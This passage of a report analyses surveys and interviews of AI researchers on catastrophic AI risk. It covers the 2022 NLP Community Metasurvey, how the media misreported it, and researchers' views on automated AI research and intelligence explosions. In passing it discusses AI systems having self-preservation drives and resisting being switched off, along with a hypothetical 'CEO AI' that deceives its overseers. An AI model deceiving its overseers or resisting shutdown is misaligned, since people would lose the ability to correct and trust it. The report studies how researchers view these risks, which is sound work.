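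Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that people can always turn a bad system off and that AGI should come soon. Those who expected AIs to have drives toward self-preservation were more likely to say that researchers should be concerned. Field called these two worldviews "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

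The tool view is incompatible with the first step of the instrumental incentives argument, which is that a capable system has a goal reaching some way into the future. One respondent argued from current systems that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". If future systems stay like that, the later steps of the argument don't apply. The agent view is that future systems will have such goals, and a researcher who holds it also has a reason to doubt that an off switch would work.

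This is a useful description of the disagreement, but it doesn't show that experts belong to two separate groups. Field looked for correlations between answers and did not sort people into clusters. Correlations also appear when people vary continuously, as they do in height and weight.

The standard deviation gives a rough measure of how polarized experts were on whether AIs will be tools. It was 1.07 points, whereas an even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would have given 2, so opinion was clearly not bunched at the extremes. An even split between "agree" and "disagree" would have given 1, so the figure can't rule out two moderate camps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI risk and economic growth, nevertheless cites the survey as evidence of "two polarized camps".

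Field found that answers to the statement about AI welfare had little to do with answers to the others, even though the small group of safety researchers agreed with it strongly. This also fits poorly with the idea of two complete worldviews, because one would expect people who see future AIs as something like a new species to believe more readily that some of them have welfare that matters.

The remaining correlations may reflect ordinary consistency between answers more than a worldview. People who said we should build AGI "soon" averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off, and those who said we should never build it averaged 1.8. Someone who believes AIs can always be turned off has less reason to fear a catastrophe or to delay AGI, so that one belief could explain several of the answers.

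### How many had heard of instrumental convergence

Field also asked how well people knew four terms from AI safety research, two of which have not yet appeared in this report. "Scalable oversight" covers methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, and "coherent extrapolated volition" is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The possible answers were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". The middle column below is what remains after subtracting the other columns from the total.

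| Term | Knew a fair amount or more | Knew a little | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 16% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 15% | 77% |

The paper's summary wrongly reports that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. The 21% are those who knew at least a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name and nothing more, so more than 37% had heard of it.

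Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About 43% of the same experts had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. This is roughly what people do when they train a neural network, so many of the 43% have probably done it hundreds of times. Similarly, 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives and 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", so at least 14% expected the drives while barely knowing the term.

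### Whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism

Field concluded that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the alignment literature than from disagreement with its premises. If so, the remedy is to explain the basic concepts better. *The Economics of p(doom)* repeats the idea less cautiously, stating that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure than others to the main safety considerations.

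The main evidence is a correlation of −0.23 between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. Differences in familiarity therefore account for about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.4 to −0.05.

The seven safety researchers may be responsible for much of it. They make up about 8% of the sample, and on this statement they averaged roughly 1.5 standard deviations below everyone else. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the term, they would create a correlation of about

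0.08 × 0.92 × 1.5 × (−1.5) = −0.17

even if familiarity made no difference at all among the other respondents. That would be most of the reported figure, and it would show only that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and take the risk seriously.

Another of Field's results is stronger. About 26 people knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, and 15% of them, or about four, thought we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. The seven safety researchers' average on this statement is so low that none of them can have agreed with it. Even if all seven are among the 26, about four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%, which is about half the rate among people who knew less. So familiarity and concern are probably linked to some extent outside the safety field.

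Familiarity and concern could be linked because concern leads people to read. Someone who hears the basic case for AI risk and finds it silly has no reason to learn what "coherent extrapolated volition" means, while someone who finds it worrying may spend years on the literature. In a later survey, sceptics would know less, although their scepticism came first. This explanation is most plausible for the safety researchers in Field's survey, because people seldom choose a career in preventing a danger they don't believe in.

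Grace and colleagues found the same kind of link in 2023 and gave the same warning. When they asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little. They pointed out that thinking more about a subject should improve a forecast, but that people may think about this one because they are already concerned. (For their question about five long-run outcomes, their tables disagree. One puts the median for "extremely bad" at 5% in both groups, while another has 71% of those who had thought a lot giving it more than 10%. Both can't be right.)

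*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of concerned people seeking out information. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was 40–60%, compared with 5% for the 1,321 researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The size of the gap is uninformative because the audience was not made up of AI researchers, the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime. But the talks can't have caused the gap, because the audience answered before they began, so it would be a mistake to survey an audience like this only afterwards and attribute its concern to the talks.

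A third factor could also produce both familiarity and concern. In Gates's interviews, inference and reinforcement learning researchers were more likely than others to have heard of AI alignment and were among the most likely to accept the alignment argument. Perhaps hearing about alignment persuaded them, or perhaps their daily work both made the problem look real and brought them into contact with people who discuss it.

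The best way to separate these explanations is to inform people and see whether their views change. Field's readings barely changed anyone's views, but they took only five minutes. Gates's interviews were much longer, yet 42% of those who judged the alignment argument never called it valid. That share would probably be smaller if most sceptics were sceptical only because they hadn't encountered the argument. A defender of Field's explanation could fairly reply that an hour with one interviewer is no substitute for reading the literature, and that the CEO AI was not a very good example.

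People who know the literature well still disagree widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from zero for LeCun, through about 50% for Christiano and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months of structured discussion and "yielded little convergence". These cases show that knowing the arguments isn't enough to produce agreement, but they don't show how a typical researcher would respond, because the people were unusual and the projects that feature them select for disagreement.

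A sceptic could adapt Field's unfamiliarity explanation to claim that concern about AI comes from not understanding how it works, since Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts than the others. Many researchers believe something like this. Grace and colleagues asked 671 people in 2023, and 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. The correlation between familiarity and concern is no better evidence for this view than for Field's.

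Still, new information may have mattered to some of Gates's interviewees. Almost all of the 12 people who later reported taking new actions in their work had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. About 59% of the whole group hadn't either, so chance alone would give around seven of the 12. But the difference is only four or five people.

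## The 2022 survey of language-processing researchers

Gates interviewed only about a dozen NLP researchers, 58% of whom never accepted the alignment argument. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues reported the results of a much larger survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey of May and June 2022, in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). The survey asked whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and 36% of those who took a side agreed. Within a year, some websites were misreporting this as a third of experts believing that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

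### Who took part

The organizers wanted the views of active NLP researchers. They defined these as people with at least two papers from the previous three years in the main conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. By their count, 6,323 people qualified. They emailed the ACL's members, handed out flyers and stickers at its conference in Dublin, posted on Twitter and in Slack groups, and sent personal invitations to authors with at least eight recent papers. They promised to give $10 to charity for each person who took part.

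Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met the definition, and the published percentages refer only to them. They make up about 5% of the target population. Nobody knows how many researchers saw an advertisement for the survey and ignored it, so this figure is not an ordinary response rate.

The sample was lopsided in several ways. People living in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while those in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. About three quarters of respondents followed NLP discussions on Twitter, and 37% had heard about the survey there. Faculty and senior managers made up 41% of respondents, which is probably more than their share of the field. A random sample of 327 would give the 36% figure a margin of error of about five points, but these respondents chose to take part, and the error from that self-selection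 could be larger.

Most of the survey's 32 statements were about controversies other than AI risk, such as the influence of private companies, the value of benchmarks and the carbon footprint of large models, so people who worried about AI catastrophes had little special reason to take part. But some respondents came through the organizers' personal networks, and one organizer was Sam Bowman, whose essay urging NLP researchers to engage with AI safety was among the texts that Gates and Burns tested.

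### Opinions and guesses

For each statement, respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral answer, and respondents were told to choose a "weak" answer even if they leaned only slightly to one side. The 36% therefore includes people who were barely inclined to agree. Anyone who could not take a side could say that they didn't know enough or that the question made no sense. Fewer than 20% did so on any statement, and the percentages exclude them.

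After each group of statements, respondents guessed what percentage of the target population would at least weakly agree with each statement. They chose from five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. The organizers averaged the guesses using the midpoint of each range, so 40–60% counted as 50%.

The guesses show that researchers can misjudge opinion in their own field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree that existing techniques, given enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed, which was the survey's largest gap between guessed and actual agreement.

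### The wording of the catastrophe statement

Respondents had to say whether they agreed that it was "plausible" for a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" to result this century from "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems". Someone can agree without accepting either the alignment argument or the instrumental incentives argument.

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in the conference version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* that "plausible" could mean anything from "possible" to "likely". The same survey result could therefore come from researchers who agree completely about the risk or from researchers who are deeply divided over it. If every researcher put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, and 36% of them thought that was high enough to call plausible, the survey would find 36% agreement. It would find the same if 36% of researchers put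 the chance at 60% and everyone else put it at zero.

The phrase "decisions made by AI" does not require AGI. A simple program that mistakes a flock of birds for incoming missiles makes a decision in this sense, even though its designers may have given it the right objective and it has no incentive to resist being switched off. The phrase also leaves some cases of misuse unclear. If a general orders an attack and an AI system picks the targets, respondents could disagree about whose decision caused the deaths.

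Some respondents rejected the phrase, commenting that AI systems do not make decisions, because people choose the training data, the design and how to use the system. A person with this view might disagree with the statement and still expect AI to do enormous harm.

The comparison with nuclear war sets a high threshold, but one lower than extinction, since an all-out nuclear war could kill much of humanity and still leave survivors. Other researchers have used "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In an expert study that Axios covered in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe.

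Several respondents thought the comparison with nuclear war was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues concluded that 36% underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. That seems right for negative impacts in general, but as an estimate of concern about extinction, 36% is more likely too high than too low. This is because nearly everyone who thought AI decisions could plausibly cause human extinction this century should have agreed with the statement, along with others who had a smaller disaster in mind.

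### What those who agreed may have had in mind

Women were more likely than average to agree (46%), as were people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP (53%). This implies that about a third of respondents who were not women agreed, and about 30% of those who did not consider themselves part of a minority. The two groups may overlap, because respondents decided for themselves whether they belonged to a minority, and women, who made up only a quarter of respondents, may have counted themselves as part of one.

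Michael and colleagues suggested that these respondents were more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology because existing technology has harmed their groups disproportionately. Nobody asked respondents for their reasons, so this is speculation. If it is correct, many of them were probably thinking more about careless or unjust uses of AI than about a system that pursues the wrong goal.

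The written comments are better evidence of how differently people read the statement. Some called it ridiculous to think that AI would cause a nuclear war, because nobody would hand it the "big red button". Others thought that even an AI system with a minor role, such as providing one of many warning signals, could cause a catastrophe by making a mistake at a tense moment. Respondents also mentioned systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions and set off a weapons launch. These respondents all pictured an actual nuclear war, although the statement used one only as a measure of how bad the catastrophe would be.

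A faulty warning system is a very different danger from the CEO AI in Gates's interviews, which misleads its overseers because the deception works. More reliable software would prevent the false alarm but could make the CEO AI better at deceiving people. The 36% would include both researchers worried about false alarms and researchers worried about deception.

Michael and colleagues also looked for opinions that tended to go together. One set, which they called "Deep Learning Pessimism", combined the belief that a catastrophe is plausible with the beliefs that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, that work on explaining models is on the wrong track, and that the field won't do much good in future. Statements about AGI were most prominent in a different set, "Concern about Fast Progress", whose five strongest items did not include the catastrophe statement.

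This fits the idea that many people who agreed were worried about AI that works badly, and fewer about AI that is too capable. The evidence is weak, because the pessimistic set accounts for only about 5% of the variation in respondents' answers and background characteristics. People who found a catastrophe plausible were also somewhat more likely to agree with the statements about AGI.

Roughly three quarters of the respondents who found a catastrophe plausible still expected future NLP research to have a good effect on the world overall. Respondents with this expectation were less likely than the others to find a catastrophe plausible (32% compared with 60%), but they made up 87% of all respondents.

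Michael and colleagues suggested that many respondents either did not take "plausible" to mean "likely" or thought the possible benefits outweighed the risk. A simpler explanation is that one statement is about NLP research and the other is about AI of every kind, so a researcher could fear automated weapons and still think better translation software is good for the world.

### Automation, AGI and what colleagues believed

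The table compares the answers to several related statements with the average guess.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| NLP research will have a good effect on the world in future | 87% | 71% |
| Automation of work could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| NLP researchers should make understanding AGI a significant priority | 58% | 56% |
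| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Existing techniques on a larger scale could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

The automation statement also asked what AI could "plausibly" do this century. Twice as many people agreed with it as with the catastrophe statement, so at least roughly 37% of respondents must have agreed with only the automation statement. These respondents were not willing to call every dramatic outcome plausible. But losing one's job to a machine is also easier to imagine than a catastrophe with no stated cause.

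The 58% who wanted AGI to be a priority did not necessarily fear it. The full statement mentioned AGI's benefits as well as its risks, so someone who expected it to cure diseases could agree for that reason. The organizers deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should adopt. Two people who agreed that recent models were steps toward AGI may therefore have had different definitions in mind.

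Of respondents who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% believed that recent work was moving toward it, compared with 37% of those who did not. Of all respondents, 23% thought automation could transform society but didn't want AGI to be a priority, so some researchers evidently took large effects of AI seriously without thinking in terms of AGI.

On average, respondents predicted that 37% of their colleagues would find a catastrophe plausible, and 36% did. The average guess would have been well below the true figure if many researchers had been privately worried but thought they were almost alone, and too high if a few outspoken people had made the field seem more worried than it was. Respondents did overestimate agreement with the statement about scale.

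The average guess of 37% was close to the true figure of 36%, but some respondents must have guessed too high. If everyone had known the true figure, they would all have chosen the 20–40% band, and the average guess would have been 30%. Across all the statements, individual guesses were off by about 20 points on average, and respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were slightly less accurate than the rest. The survey therefore rules out a large shared mistake about colleagues' concern, but many individuals were still wrong about it.

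Respondents guessed the views of all 6,323 researchers, but the organizers could compare the guesses only with the answers of the 327 who took part. Researchers in China made up 3% of respondents but 9% of ACL members. If their views on catastrophic risk differ from those of other researchers, the true figure for the field could be some way from 36%, and the guesses could be less accurate than they seem.

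Some researchers use the difference between people's answers and their guesses about how others will answer as a clue to which answer is correct. When only a well-informed minority knows a fact, the right answer tends to be more popular than people expect. Michael and colleagues noted that this method has had mixed success with predictions about the future. It doesn't help with the catastrophe statement, because the level of agreement was almost exactly what respondents expected.

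### How "plausible" became "will"

Michael and colleagues gave each statement a short label for use in charts. The label for this one, "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", leaves out the word "plausible". They noted in the 2022 paper that respondents saw only the full statements, but readers can easily copy a chart without that note.

The label reached a much larger audience through the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), an annual review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its chapter on public opinion reproduced the results with the labels but not the statement. The accompanying text was restrained, saying that "only 36%" of researchers felt that AI decisions could cause such a catastrophe. It also credited the survey to "a group of American researchers", but some journalists missed this attribution.

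*Fortune* ran the story on 10 April 2023 as *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*. Bove (2023) wrote that 36% of researchers were "warning" of this outcome, but they had only agreed, perhaps weakly, with a statement in a long questionnaire. Bove also referred to "Stanford researchers surveyed", as if the respondents worked there. Futurism went further and credited Stanford with conducting the survey.

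The researchers answered the survey about five months before ChatGPT was released. But Bove's article opened with ChatGPT's success and the worry that AI was changing too fast, so a reader would naturally think the researchers were reacting to ChatGPT.

Fox News ran its own article the same day. Koberg (2023), in *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, presented agreement that something was plausible as a prediction, which made the researchers sound more certain. Koberg also misquoted the statement, replacing "plausible" with "possible", usually a weaker word, which made the statement sound less demanding. Koberg did point out that more researchers had disagreed with the statement than agreed, which few of the other reports mentioned.

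Others misunderstood the comparison with nuclear war. The Jerusalem Post asked "How could AI lead to a nuclear catastrophe?" and noted that the survey did not exactly explain this. But the catastrophe in the statement was not necessarily nuclear. Some respondents had made the same mistake, even though they were shown the full statement.

The last step came from Atlas VPN, which sold internet privacy software. IT-Online and Electronic Specifier both published its summary, which began by claiming that more than a third of "credible AI experts" believe AI will cause a nuclear-level catastrophe this century. IT-Online's version quoted the survey statement a few paragraphs later, again with "possible" in place of "plausible". The opening claim did not follow from that statement.

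A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe could agree with the original statement but would reject Atlas VPN's version. The survey puts a rough upper limit of 36% on the share of respondents who believed that AI will cause a catastrophe, since anyone who did should also have found one plausible. The true share was probably much smaller, because many of those who agreed expected their field to do good.

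Some reports exaggerated less. IFLScience kept the word "could", writing that around a third of researchers "believe it could cause a catastrophe". But it described the respondents as scientists and researchers working in AI, and several other headlines also called them researchers without naming their field. The respondents all came from a single subfield, and Gates's small sample gives some reason to think that opinion differs between subfields.

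### Later surveys of single fields

Nobody appears to have repeated the NLP Community Metasurvey or asked researchers in another subfield about its catastrophe statement. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) lists the metasurvey among earlier surveys of NLP researchers without mentioning a second round. Its own survey covers several research communities, but it concerns what they mean by "intelligence" and whether it applies to language models.

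NLP researchers have taken part in other surveys since 2022. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) surveyed 138 NLP researchers and practitioners between March and June of that year about interpretability research and its influence on the field. The organizers recruited them in much the same way, through their own networks, social media and mailing lists. But researchers' opinions about the usefulness of interpretability research don't show what they think about catastrophic risk.

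*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) also used the guessing method, in a survey about a different subject. It asked several groups of experts how likely it was that digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experiences, would exist by 2040, and asked each group to guess its own median answer. Specialists in the subject guessed 42%, while the true median was 50.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Experts in philosophy, science and social science guessed 33.2%, and the true median was 35%. Like the NLP researchers, both groups had a fairly accurate idea, on average, of what their colleagues thought.

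The survey has not been repeated, so there is no way to tell how NLP researchers' views on catastrophe have changed since ChatGPT. When they responded, 30% expected funding and jobs in their field to fall by at least half within ten years, and few believed that enlarging existing systems would be enough. Michael and colleagues suspected in 2023 that GPT-4 had changed opinions about scale and AGI. Opinions about catastrophe may have changed too, though not necessarily toward more concern. Better systems could have reassured researchers who worried about unreliable software making fatal mistakes, and alarmed those who had thought AI too weak to be dangerous.

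A new survey could measure the change by repeating the old statement word for word. To clarify what the answers mean, it would also need to ask respondents for a probability and ask whether they are picturing a malfunction, a deliberate human attack or a system pursuing a goal of its own.

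## Company researchers and academics on automated AI research

About three quarters of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 worked at universities. In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed 25 people about AI that does AI research, including 11 who worked or had worked at a frontier lab. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that 20 of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed much more about whether it would make AI progress accelerate out of control.

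### The feedback argument

The idea that AI could speed up its own improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. It has four steps:

1. AI systems become good enough to do part of an AI researcher's job.
2. Their work helps to produce better AI systems.
3. The better systems do more of the research, and do it faster.
4. Each round of improvement takes less time than the last, until the process no longer needs people.

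An "intelligence explosion" requires the fourth step, which does not follow from the other three. For example, engineers have long used computer chips to design better chips without causing an intelligence explosion. Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so the outcome depends on whether the AI workforce improves faster than the problems get harder.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this balance with a number r, the returns to research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the total effort ever spent on AI software makes the systems 2^r times as productive. The next doubling of total effort requires twice as much work, but the workforce is 2^r times as productive, so it takes 2/2^r times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.5, the next three take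 about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. If r is 0.5, they take about 17, 24 and 34 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI, which would mean acceleration, but they caution that the data are limited. The loop could also slow because experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether computing power would slow the loop.

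Field did not give interviewees this formula. When the term "intelligence explosion" came up, Field defined it as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people. Field also asked about *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AI goes from roughly AGI to superintelligence within a year, and summarized it for anyone who hadn't read it.

### Who took part

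Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 (14%) agreed. Seven had written papers on automated AI research, including critiques. Eight came from workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR on topics such as AI for writing code and models that improve themselves. The other ten came from referrals and contacts made through the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains people in AI safety research and funded the study.

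Seven participants worked at frontier labs and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, five of them doctoral students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered 14 main questions about how AI might speed up research, whether companies would release such systems, how worried people were, and what governments should do.

With this recruiting method, "20 of 25" does not reliably mean 80% of any larger group. Contacts from a safety program are probably more worried than other researchers. Field did ask participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, which made the sample more varied but not representative. The academics were also unusual, because many had worked on related topics. One doctoral student told Field, "I don't even think the majority of AI researchers even think about this problem."

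### What worried them

In 18 of the 25 transcripts, Field found the view that automated AI research would amplify other risks. "It just speeds up other threat models," said a researcher at a nonprofit. But Field had asked participants whether they saw ways it would significantly amplify other risks, so some of the 18 may have just agreed with the suggestion rather than thought of it themselves.

In seventeen transcripts, interviewees mentioned what Field calls "adaptation lag", the fear that AI will advance faster than people and institutions can understand or control it. None of the questions was directly about this, although Field's definition of an intelligence explosion included growth "beyond our comprehension". Fewer interviewees mentioned power concentrating in whichever company or country gets there first (six), people losing their jobs or relevance (six), or commercial pressure to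 use the systems too quickly (three). The paper's abstract nevertheless lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns.

None of the 14 questions presented the alignment argument or the instrumental incentives argument. A participant could call automated AI research a severe risk out of concern about misuse, for example that it might bring forward AI that helps terrorists design a virus. The 20 people therefore did not necessarily accept either argument.

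Their worry about speed does, however, affect a common reply to the alignment argument, that developers will fix problems as part of their normal work. Fixing problems this way requires time between one generation of AI and the next. If several generations arrive within a few months, developers may still be fixing a system that its successors have already replaced.

Outsiders may also not see the newest systems. Twenty participants had a clear view on whether companies would release AI that can do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it internal, four expected a public release, and six said it would depend on things like the company or the government. (The abstract gives a different figure, saying that 17 of 25 expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve such systems for internal use. Even adding all six conditional answers to the ten gives only 16.)

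Interviewees who expected secrecy usually reasoned that a released model would help competitors. In ten transcripts, interviewees also mentioned scarce computing power. A former company researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, so using it to sell access to customers would be wasteful. A startup founder disagreed because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue.

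Participants were split on "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. Five people clearly preferred transparency rules, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed thresholds. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, later wrote that interviewees "universally agreed" on making AI developments more visible to the government and the public, a stronger claim than the paper's count supports.

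### Doubts about explosive growth

Sixteen transcripts contained technical doubts about explosive growth, and 20 people ranked automated AI research among the most serious risks, so at least 11 people must have done both. The two views are compatible, because AI that only doubles the speed of research would still leave society less time to adapt.

The paper reports in one passage that only two people clearly dismissed the premise that AI could recursively improve itself, and in another that all but one acknowledged the possibility. Either way, the sceptics mostly accepted the first three steps of the argument and doubted the fourth.

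Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Some thought AI lacked creativity. Two thought it could generate plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell which were good. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience have trouble picking out the valuable ones. The student thought a model that learns from typical examples might get very good at producing mediocre ideas.

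Eight researchers interviewed a year earlier for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had described their work in similar terms. They considered planning vital but fairly quick, and spent much of their time coding and debugging. Six of them thought that AI able to pass some example tests, such as swapping a component of a model or fixing a difficult bug, would automate a substantial share of their hours. Owen put this share at perhaps half. If half of a project's hours disappeared and the rest stayed the same, the project would finish twice as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to help with the remaining work.

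Owen's participants mostly disagreed about when this would happen. Two expected AI agents to write the code and run experiments from plain-language instructions within five years. Two expected only a modest effect, and one of these called a 20–50% gain in productivity extremely optimistic. The other four were in between. After only two years, the two optimists look closest to the truth. Chan and colleagues report that some research staff at leading AI companies delegate all their coding to AI, and that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026.

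In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies what would happen if AI came up with the ideas as well. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes the interviews. The interviewees imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, each with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much mental work in total. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate. The last column of the table follows from the interviewees' estimates.

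| Researcher | Progress that normally takes | Time in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
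| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 times |

The most optimistic researcher expected 900 times the labour to produce only 20 times the progress. The main reason was that the copies would have to wait for experiments to run. One interviewee was glad that others saw computing power as a bottleneck, because "the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying".

These estimates don't settle whether an explosion would follow, because the scenario fixed the copies' skills at a human level, while the feedback argument depends on the copies getting better. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over longer periods, as it would if improvements compounded, but researcher 4 expected it to shrink. The five came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Leibowich and colleagues thought they best represented researchers who expect fast progress. Even so, most of them predicted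 a speed-up of ten times or less.

### Labs and universities

Field asked whether there was already a fairly clear path to automating AI research or large obstacles remained. Of the 21 people who clearly addressed this, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers, according to Field's later article. Most of those at frontier labs saw a clear path, while academics were more divided and several saw major obstacles. In Gates's 2022 interviews, by contrast, employer made little difference to whether people accepted the two arguments.

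Company researchers often attributed the gap to what they had seen at work. A former lab employee said people there remembered what AI was like two and four years earlier and all the arguments that it would stall, which "just turned out to be false". They also said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI. By contrast, a professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and a doctoral student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

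The field's history helps explain the academics' caution. In a report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) describes several "winters" that followed exaggerated promises. Researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and before the deep learning boom many in machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Academics might therefore keep quiet about an intelligence explosion, but this doesn't show that they are wrong to doubt it.

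Some participants at the labs also acknowledged that people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to join. If such people leave universities for companies, company researchers and academics will disagree even if working at a company changes nobody's mind. Sceptics added that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. But Field's participants spoke anonymously, so they had little to gain from impressing investors. They could still have come to believe their employers' claims, or they could own shares that make them want those claims to be true.

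The four former lab employees offer a small test of these explanations. They had also watched AI improve while working at a lab, but they had mixed views about future progress, which suggests that experience alone does not produce confidence. People with doubts may be more likely to leave, though. Even those who have correctly predicted progress for years have never seen AI research run without people, so their record is better evidence about the next few models than about an intelligence explosion.

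Some participants did not fit the divide between company researchers and academics. One professor told Field there was no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, while a researcher at a frontier lab expected gradual change. Geography may also explain some of the gap. A professor in China reported that people on the social network Weibo did not believe in an intelligence explosion, and participants with European perspectives described similar scepticism.

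The groups had only seven and nine people, so differences between them could well be due to chance. Even a split of six out of seven against four out of nine would occur by chance about one time in seven. The sorting was also uncertain, because Field alone developed the tags for recurring themes and nobody measured whether a second analyst would have agreed. For positions such as whether the path was clear, Field gave the transcripts to Claude, which could answer "unsure". The participants' own descriptions of their workplaces are therefore better evidence of a divide than the counts.

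AAAI's report included a much larger poll of 475 people, 67% of them mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. The poll found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered the ones on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

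The view of the poll's 76% is compatible with that of the 12 of Field's 21 interviewees who thought existing trends would be enough, because the interviewees were talking about matching AI researchers, a narrower ability than AGI. An AI system could be bad at many jobs and still help to invent the new approach that AGI requires, so someone who agrees with the 76% can still accept the feedback argument. In the same poll, 77% would put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which suggests that many who doubted AGI was close still took risk into account.

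### Milestones since the interviews

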